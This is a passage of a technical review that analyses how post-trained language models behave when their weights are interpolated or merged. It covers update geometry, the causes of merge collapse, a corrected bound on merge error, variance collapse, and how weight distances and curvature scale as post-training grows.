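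*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) also reports mostly perpendicular updates from separate training runs on Qwen3-4B. The update from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had a cosine of about 0.06 with the SFT update. The updates from two forms of on-policy reinforcement learning were also nearly perpendicular to the SFT update, and they pointed slightly against each other, with a cosine of −0.16.

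On this evidence, later stages mostly add to earlier changes in the weights, though their effects on behavior could still conflict. One cosine for a whole model doesn't show whether the updates oppose each other in some layers, and a perpendicular update can still suppress earlier learned behavior, such as refusing certain requests.

### Which merges collapse?

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* that conflicts between weights do not explain why merging fails. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and merged the eight specialists from each base model with five methods. They also merged 25 random groups of eight Mistral-7B adapters with three methods. In two thirds of these groups, the worst-hit task lost more than 30% of its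 specialist's score. Only one group kept every task within 10% of its specialist's score.

The worst of eight results is a harsh measure, and the damage varied widely. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B on five GLUE tasks.

| Task | Specialist | Simple average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
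| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

Some of these scores probably reflect how the models answered more than what they could do. SST-2 has two possible labels, so guessing would score about 50%. The DARE merge's score of zero suggests that it did not produce readable labels. The three merged models would get identical QQP scores if they all gave every pair the same label.

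The WNLI result is the most dramatic and the least reliable. WNLI has only 71 development examples, according to *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), and the scores Cao and colleagues report are multiples of 1/71, so each answer is worth 1.4 points. The fall from 78.9% to 19.7% is still far too large to be chance. But 19.7% is also far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the merged model was systematically choosing the wrong label. According to *GLUE* (2018), some development examples reuse training sentences in ways that make a model relying on memory answer incorrectly. The merge may have kept the memorized answers and lost the reasoning that overrode them.

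Cao and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters much more than the merging method. But on GLUE, task arithmetic and spherical interpolation mostly scored within a point of simple averaging, so these three of the five methods hardly tested different merges. DARE did much worse, losing 66% on average with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22% for simple averaging. *Demystifying Mergeability*, which studied image models, found that pairs suited to one method can fail with another, although similar gradients and overlapping main directions helped with all five methods it tested.

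To find out what predicts failure, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists. They compared the losses with four measures of weight conflict, including the share of opposite signs, the relative size of the differences and the cosine between task vectors. None correlated significantly with the loss under any merging method. They also measured how far apart the two models' final-layer activations were on 40 inputs, five from each task. This distance correlated with the loss for every method except DARE, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006.

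With 28 pairs, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, which accounts for roughly a third of the variation. The strongest weight measure had a correlation of about 0.33, so the lack of significance does not rule out a relation. The pairs are also not independent, since each model appears in seven of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than these p-values reflect.

For merges of eight models, Cao and colleagues give each task a difficulty score, which is high when the activations of its specialist model differ from those of the others. Across the GLUE tasks, difficulty has a correlation of about 0.89 with the smallest loss under any merging method, but this depends mostly on QQP and WNLI. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.6 over six tasks, which could easily be due to chance. In one adapter group, the score identified the task that lost 76% under simple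 averaging but missed two others that lost 30% and 40%.

They also replaced the worst task in another group with more compatible ones, and the worst loss under TIES fell from 71% to 18% or 19%. This is weak support for the score, because the next-worst task in the original group had lost only 15.5%. Removing the failed task without replacing it might have worked as well.

Distance between activations still seems worth measuring, and unlike sign conflict, it is defined for a base model and its aligned version. Cao and colleagues did not test it on such a pair.

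### What the bound says

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem about how closely one merged model can match several specialists. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two specialists' activations, and let d be the number of activations in the layer. The error is the squared distance from the merged model's activations to those of the specialist it matches worst. Their introduction says that no merge that averages the models can have an error below

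Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)).

The formula is wrong for two models. The midpoint between two representations is Δ/2 from each, so its squared error is Δ²/4 in any dimension. The formula instead gives Δ²/3 for d = 2 and almost Δ²/2 for the thousands of dimensions in a language model.

The theorem is more accurate than the introduction. It states that some merge has an error no larger than the formula gives, and that every merge has an error of at least Δ²/4. The formula comes from Jung's theorem, which gives the radius of a ball large enough to hold any set of points with a given greatest distance between them. A set needs a ball that large only when it contains d + 1 points that are all that distance apart. In a plane, three such points form an equilateral triangle, whose center has a squared distance of Δ²/3 from each corner.

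The number of models matters more than the size of the layer. N points span at most N − 1 dimensions, so the worst case for N models is

Δ² × (N − 1)/(2N).

This is 0.25Δ² for two models and about 0.44Δ² for eight. It also requires treating the activations for all inputs as one long vector. The published proof instead finds a best center for each input, but a merge must use the same mixing proportions for every input.

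A more serious problem is that the proof assumes activations change linearly with the weights. Cao and colleagues derive this from linear mode connectivity, but the loss can stay flat even when activations change nonlinearly. The theorem also assumes that every mixture has a low training loss, and this assumption fails when a merge collapses.

The lower bound of Δ²/4 needs neither assumption. It follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any single model, including one trained on all the tasks together. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, such a model scored within two points of the separate specialists. A large Δ therefore means that no single model can reproduce every specialist's activations, but one model may still be able to do all their tasks.

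### Merging models found in the wild

People who merge released models often combine whatever they can find. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) imitated this practice in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four models (two Llama and two Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters), merged random subsets of each model's versions using six methods, and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

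Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. It beat the starting model in 49% of the merges of two models, 88% of the merges of four and every merge of six or more. The average gain was about 1% even when all twelve models were merged. Still, three quarters of the separate fine-tuned models scored below their starting model, and in three of the four families, merges of four or more models usually beat the best fine-tuned model. TIES stayed close to the starting model. Two methods that rebuild the update from its main directions moved the weights much farther and lowered the scores.

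Cancellation probably helped here. Hitit and colleagues ran task arithmetic with a setting that averages the task vectors instead of summing them, and the vectors were nearly perpendicular. The average of twelve perpendicular vectors of length d has length d/√12, or 0.29d, while their sum has length 3.46d. The merged model therefore stays close to the starting model, and damage specific to one fine-tuned version largely disappears.

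When the twelve vectors were averaged, the scores barely changed as the merging strength rose from 0.1 to 1.9, but dropped at 10. When the vectors were summed instead, the scores fell quickly within the ordinary range. This is expected from the vectors' lengths, since averaging twelve vectors at strength 10 gives the same update as summing them at strength 0.83.

TIES was more sensitive to strength. Hitit and colleagues suggest that trimming and voting remove the small and opposing changes that would otherwise cancel, which makes the merged update longer. They used a strength of 0.1 to keep TIES stable, which helps explain why TIES achieved so little.

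Conflict also depended on how the models were chosen. When Hitit and colleagues merged three math and three medical versions of Qwen3, most methods did about as well on each subject as they did with that subject's three models alone. The randomly chosen Llama-3.2-3B pool contained a version trained for safety and another that its developer had modified to stop refusing requests. None of the sixteen benchmarks tests responses to harmful requests, so the results do not show which change prevailed.

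### Shrinking activations

Averaging can also weaken the signals inside a network. The midpoint between two weight vectors of equal length is shorter than either, unless they point the same way. Shorter weights tend to produce smaller activations that vary less between inputs, an effect called variance collapse. In merges of independently trained networks, *Vanishing Feature* (2024) traces this effect to the part of the activations that depends on the input, since the part that comes only from the biases is the same for every input.

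Wang and colleagues measured activations in merges of models from the Qwen2.5-14B family. Their method, Karcher merging, averages the weights' directions on a sphere, then rescales the result to their typical length. Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations span.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Simple average | TIES | Karcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, layer 8 | 870 | 162 | 41 | 1,155 |
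| Effective rank, layer 8 | 115 | 387 | 809 | 96 |
| Variance, layer 32 | 1,047 | 186 | 58 | 1,121 |
| Effective rank, layer 32 | 635 | 1,404 | 1,188 | 633 |

The variance shrinks sharply under simple averaging and even more under TIES. But the effective rank rises, although the paper's text describes a rank collapse that Karcher merging prevents. A single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the original model, according to another measure in the paper. Averaging probably shrank that direction most, which would lower the variance and give the remaining directions a larger share of it. So low variance doesn't prove that the model has lost its features.

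The benchmark scores don't follow the variance closely either. With four merged models, the average over five tests was 0.588 for simple averaging, 0.563 for TIES and 0.603 for Karcher merging. With five, simple averaging fell only to 0.542 and Karcher merging rose to 0.610. TIES dropped to 0.253, about the level of guessing, and stayed there with up to eleven models.

This sudden drop may be due more to one distant model than to the number of models. Simple averaging gives the fifth model's changes a weight of one fifth, but TIES can keep them at full strength wherever they are large enough to win the sign vote and no other surviving change has the same sign. The pool included a Qwen2.5-Coder model and several reasoning models, but Wang and colleagues do not say which was added fifth.

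Shrinkage, unlike sign conflict, can occur between a parent and its child. If two models' weights have equal length and a relative distance r, their midpoint has √(1 − r²/4) times that length. At the distances given earlier, the midpoint is about 0.003% shorter for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version, and about 9% shorter for the base and Coder models. The 9% loss could add up over many layers, although normalization corrects some of it. One could measure how much of the damage comes from shrinkage by restoring the length of each layer's weights in the collapsed Coder mixtures and repeating the tests.

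## Do the limits tighten as post-training compute grows?

More post-training compute will make interpolation fail more often only if the extra compute moves the weights farther and longer lines have higher barriers. Neither is guaranteed, since extra compute often moves the weights less than one might expect, and some quite long lines have stayed usable.

### How far do extra steps move a model?

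If every training step has the same length, the distance a model moves is proportional to the number of steps when they all point in the same direction, but typically grows only with the square root of that number when their directions are random. Taking 100 times as many steps would therefore move the model 100 times as far in the first case and about 10 times as far in the second. The upper limit on the barrier given earlier would rise 10,000-fold in the first case and about 100-fold in the second.

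Long fine-tuning runs look much more like the random case. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Between steps 250 and 10,000, a 40-fold increase, the relative distance from the base model grew about fourfold under SFT (from 0.0043 to 0.017) and sixfold under DPO (from 0.0019 to 0.011). If the steps had pointed in random directions, the distance would have grown 6.3-fold.

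The evidence on reinforcement learning is less clear. In Shiromani's short GRPO runs, the distance grew 1.8 to 2.6 times between steps 25 and 150, close to the 2.4 times expected from random steps. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that most weights drift almost steadily in one direction. A straight line fitted to each weight's value over training explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. In SFT on the same base model, the line typically explained about 40% of the variation. A pure random walk would average about 44%, so only SFT looks random by this measure.

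Both results could be right if each step contains a small steady drift and a larger random part. If the two parts had moved the weights equally far after 150 steps, then after 15,000 steps the drift would have moved them ten times as far as the random part. Extrapolating from short runs would then underestimate how far the weights move in long ones.

On the other hand, the weights may change more slowly as reinforcement learning continues. *PRISM* (2026), a study of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, tracked the weights of two 8B models over 960 reinforcement learning steps. It reports that most of the change came in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the total leveled off, even though the share of noticeably changed weights kept growing. The straight-line fits don't rule this out, because a straight line would still explain 69% of the variation in a weight that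 moved steadily for the first 40% of a run and then stopped.

A drift would also be less dangerous than the distances suggest. If training follows a nearly straight path, the line between the two endpoints passes close to checkpoints that training actually visited, and those checkpoints worked. Wang, Liu and colleagues could predict later models by extrapolating from earlier ones, and by alternating extrapolation with real training steps they matched ordinary training with about a sixth of the work. So extra steps add distance fastest when the path is straight, which is also when mixtures are least likely to fail, though small deviations in billions of weights could still add up.

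The number format of the weights can matter as much as the number of training steps. Some training programs keep no 32-bit copy of the weights, so rounding erases small updates during training as well as when the developer saves the model. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way, 99% of the weights never changed at a learning rate of 0.0000005, and about 90% never changed at ten times that rate. With a 32-bit copy, the same recipes moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far.

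### How much compute goes into post-training?

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating and scoring answers, which doesn't change the weights. If a developer samples 64 answers to each problem instead of 8, generation takes eight times as much compute, but the number of updates stays the same and, with Adam, so does their approximate size. Longer answers and slower test environments also use more compute without adding updates. A larger sample does make the gradient less noisy, so successive updates may point in more similar directions and move the weights somewhat farther, but not necessarily anywhere near eight times as far.

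Generation also uses hardware inefficiently. To estimate training spending by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning reaches 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining and SFT. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip does half as much arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining or SFT.

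A company's total compute budget is an even worse guide. Final training runs are a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Epoch AI, and frontier companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. The weights from most of these experiments are never used in a released model.

Figures for post-training compute alone are scarce and often second-hand. SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of gains entirely to post-training and more reinforcement learning compute. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that the developer of the coding tool Cursor disclosed using more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model.

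If post-training used to take 1% as much compute as pretraining, matching pretraining means a hundredfold increase. By the calculation above, the model would then end up 10 to 100 times as far from its base as before. This assumes that all the extra compute goes into more steps of the same size, but in reinforcement learning much of it is probably used in other ways.

### More forgetting does not mean a higher barrier

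Moving a model farther usually makes it forget more. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* approximates the rise in loss on pretraining text as

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction).

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the forgetting if the curvature stays the same. But this quadratic approximation is convex, so it has no barrier. Halfway along the line, the loss has risen by only a quarter of the full amount, so interpolating halfway back to the base model removes three quarters of the forgetting. A barrier can arise only where the approximation fails and the loss curves downward. Heavier post-training could make interpolation more useful for some time before making it fail.

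Curvature also differs greatly between kinds of training. Shiromani estimates how much an update τ changes a model's next-token probabilities from

½τᵀFτ,

where the Fisher matrix F describes how sensitive those probabilities are to the weights. Dividing this by the average for random updates of the same length gives a ratio that Shiromani calls leverage. A leverage of 5 means that the update changes the model's predictions five times as much as a random one would.

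| Training stage | Relative distance | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining, Olmo-3-7B | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| SFT, Olmo-3-7B | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR from the base model, Olmo-3-7B | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| DPO, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 |
| RLVR after DPO, three of these models | 0.0007–0.0011 | 410–665 |

In these models, SFT covers most of the distance between base and aligned weights. It moves the weights by a relative distance about ten times the 0.015 that separates Qwen2.5-7B from its instruct version. Some recent post-training has therefore already moved models much farther than the length of the interpolation lines along which Wang measured a smooth loss.

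RLVR after DPO moved the models only about 0.001. A hundred times as many steps would move them 0.01 if the steps went in random directions and 0.1 if they all went in the same direction, both less than the 0.15 from SFT. But reinforcement learning has about 100 times the leverage of SFT, so an update a tenth as long would change the predictions about as much, assuming that random weight changes affect predictions about equally at the two starting points. By the same estimate, an update of 0.1 would change the predictions about 40 times as much as SFT did, which is far outside the range where the approximation is reliable.

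In SFT and most DPO runs, leverage falls as the model moves away from its starting weights. Over the 10,000-step runs, the estimated change in predictions grew about sixfold under SFT and ninefold under DPO, compared with the 16-fold and 33-fold growth, approximately, that constant leverage would have produced. Leverage did not fall in the short GRPO runs, and it stayed between 480 and 620 in the released RLVR checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from step 200 to step 2,600.

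*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RLVR avoids directions of high curvature, while SFT targets them. If so, extending reinforcement learning would be safer than moving the weights the same distance with SFT. But the paper uses a proxy for curvature, the weights that are largest after each weight matrix is simplified. Small changes to large weights also disappear in rounding, which could explain some of the apparent avoidance. Shiromani's more direct measurement suggests the opposite pattern.

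Leverage still can't detect a barrier, because τᵀFτ is never negative and so can't reflect downward curvature. Detecting a barrier requires measurements at interpolated weights between the two models.

### What happens on the longer lines

One such measurement fits the idea that linear interpolation eventually fails as training gets longer. Shiromani interpolated between two pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open model, one from step 32,000 and the other from the end of pretraining. At λ = 0.3, the mixture's predictions had a KL divergence of 2.66 nats from the earlier checkpoint's, compared with only 0.40 at λ = 1, the final checkpoint. The mixture was therefore much less like the earlier checkpoint than the final model was, as one would expect if interpolation had broken down. Like the collapse between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, this happened after long pretraining, not alignment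 training.

*PRISM* found no breakdown on a line longer than the SFT lines in the table. Its mid-training, an intermediate stage that teaches a base model to reason at length, moved the weights of the 8B model Granite-3.3 by a relative distance of about 0.175. As the mixture shifted from the base weights to the mid-trained weights, the share of 200 held-out MATH problems it solved rose steadily from 17% to 76%. Mixing in the reinforcement learning update then raised the share to 80%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 3% to 43% and then to 65%. The training targeted this kind of problem, so a decline in other abilities could have gone unnoticed. *PRISM* also did not measure the loss along the line.

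DeepSeek's reasoning models are a second example. Shiromani reports that the distance between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the reasoning model trained from it is 12% of the weights' norm. For the 7B version, Yang and colleagues found average accuracy rose at every step.

If distance were the main cause of failure in models of this size, the limit would lie between *PRISM*'s 0.175 and 0.83, the distance from Qwen2.5-7B to its Coder version. The post-training stages measured so far fall below that range, but a tenfold increase in SFT distance could make interpolation fail.

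### Base models that have trained for longer

The best evidence for tightening limits comes from pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, using the learning rate that worked best on that task for each checkpoint. The base model kept improving with more text, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. The effect did not appear in 7B OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

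To find the cause, the researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. With enough noise, the damage eventually outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. The same thing happened with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Even with the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, the models pretrained longest ended up worse at predicting ordinary web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets.

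A two-layer linear network suggests why. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. If noise of variance γ² then hits each weight in its d × d matrices, learning one more pattern of strength σ changes the final loss by at least

σ(2dγ² − σ).

The σ² term is the benefit of learning a pattern, and the 2dγ²σ term is the harm done when noise disturbs that pattern. Once σ falls below 2dγ², learning another pattern does more harm than good. Longer pretraining adds weaker and weaker patterns, so their σ eventually falls below this threshold.

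Rofin, Varre and Flammarion blame the falling learning rate more than the number of tokens. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, an 8B model, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling rate also can't be the only cause, because it fell to zero in all the small models above, yet the longer-trained ones were more fragile.

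Developers can reduce this fragility with sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update from slightly perturbed weights and so favors regions where small weight changes do little harm. Using it for the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training reduced forgetting after math fine-tuning by 31%. In 60-million-parameter models, its advantage over ordinary training grew as pretraining increased from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens.

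These experiments lengthen pretraining, so they are not yet evidence about the effects of more post-training. They also measure damage only in the fully post-trained model, without testing any interpolated models. They suggest that a newer base model could lose more of its old abilities from the same post-training. If nothing else changed, that would be a reason to interpolate.

### Do larger models make merging easier?

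Developers often increase model size along with training, and larger models seem to merge better. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Google's PaLM-2 with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters on eight kinds of task. They merged two to eight of these specialists at a time and divided each merged model's score by the specialists' scores. With few exceptions, larger models kept more of the specialists' performance. The differences between averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE nearly disappeared in 64B models fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned version.

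That instruction-tuned start made a large difference. A merge of eight 8B specialists trained from plain PaLM-2 kept 39% of their performance, compared with 66% for a merge of two. When the specialists were trained from an instruction-tuned PaLM-2, the figures were 86% and 91%. So more post-training can make merging easier if it happens before the specialists are trained separately. Similarly, in the reinforcement learning merges, models that shared an already tuned starting point combined best.

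Yadav, Vu and colleagues suggest that the merging methods perform alike at 64B because such large models have far more weights than their limited fine-tuning data requires. If so, the choice of method could matter more again as developers fine-tune on more data.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, covered a wider range, with 10,866 merged models made from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained nine specialists at each size and measured the loss after merging k of them. Averaged over the possible choices of specialists, the loss closely followed

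L∞ + A/(k + b),

where L∞ is the loss that merging approaches as k grows, A sets how much worse a merge of few models is, and b is a small correction. L∞ fell as models got larger, while A fell or stayed about the same. Most of the benefit came from the first five or six specialists.

Wang, Gu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, but larger models have a lower loss even without merging, so their lower L∞ doesn't show that merging degrades them less. Yadav, Vu and colleagues' comparison with the specialists is better evidence on this point, as are the small losses from merging that Ren and colleagues found at 24 billion parameters.

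The scaling study held the fine-tuning recipe fixed, and its researchers expect both L∞ and A to change with the amount of fine-tuning. As a rough guide, their theory makes A proportional to the curvature of the loss times the variance of the task vectors, so doubling the length of every task vector would quadruple A. It would then take about four times as many specialists to get equally close to L∞, which would also have changed. But the theory assumes the loss is quadratic around the base model, so it cannot predict a collapse.

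### What developers do

Yadav, Vu and colleagues name Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as well-known models that used merging. They say developers usually merge models to combine checkpoints from different data, settings or stages of training. Kimi k1.5 and the Indian-language reasoning model mentioned earlier also used merging. These cases show that merging can work in real post-training, but developers have little reason to publish the merges they discarded.

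A developer with several specialist models can train one model on their outputs instead of merging their weights. This works even when merging fails, but it also lets the developer filter out bad answers or use a different architecture. So a switch to this method isn't evidence that merging had stopped working, unless the developer gives that as the reason.

Baumann and colleagues' 20,000-step fine-tuning run and Ramé and colleagues' interpolations to successive RLHF checkpoints come closest to a direct test, but neither study measured the loss or a broad range of abilities. For RLVR, Shiromani measured leverage at successive checkpoints but did not test the mixtures, while *PRISM* tested mixtures with only the final model of each run.
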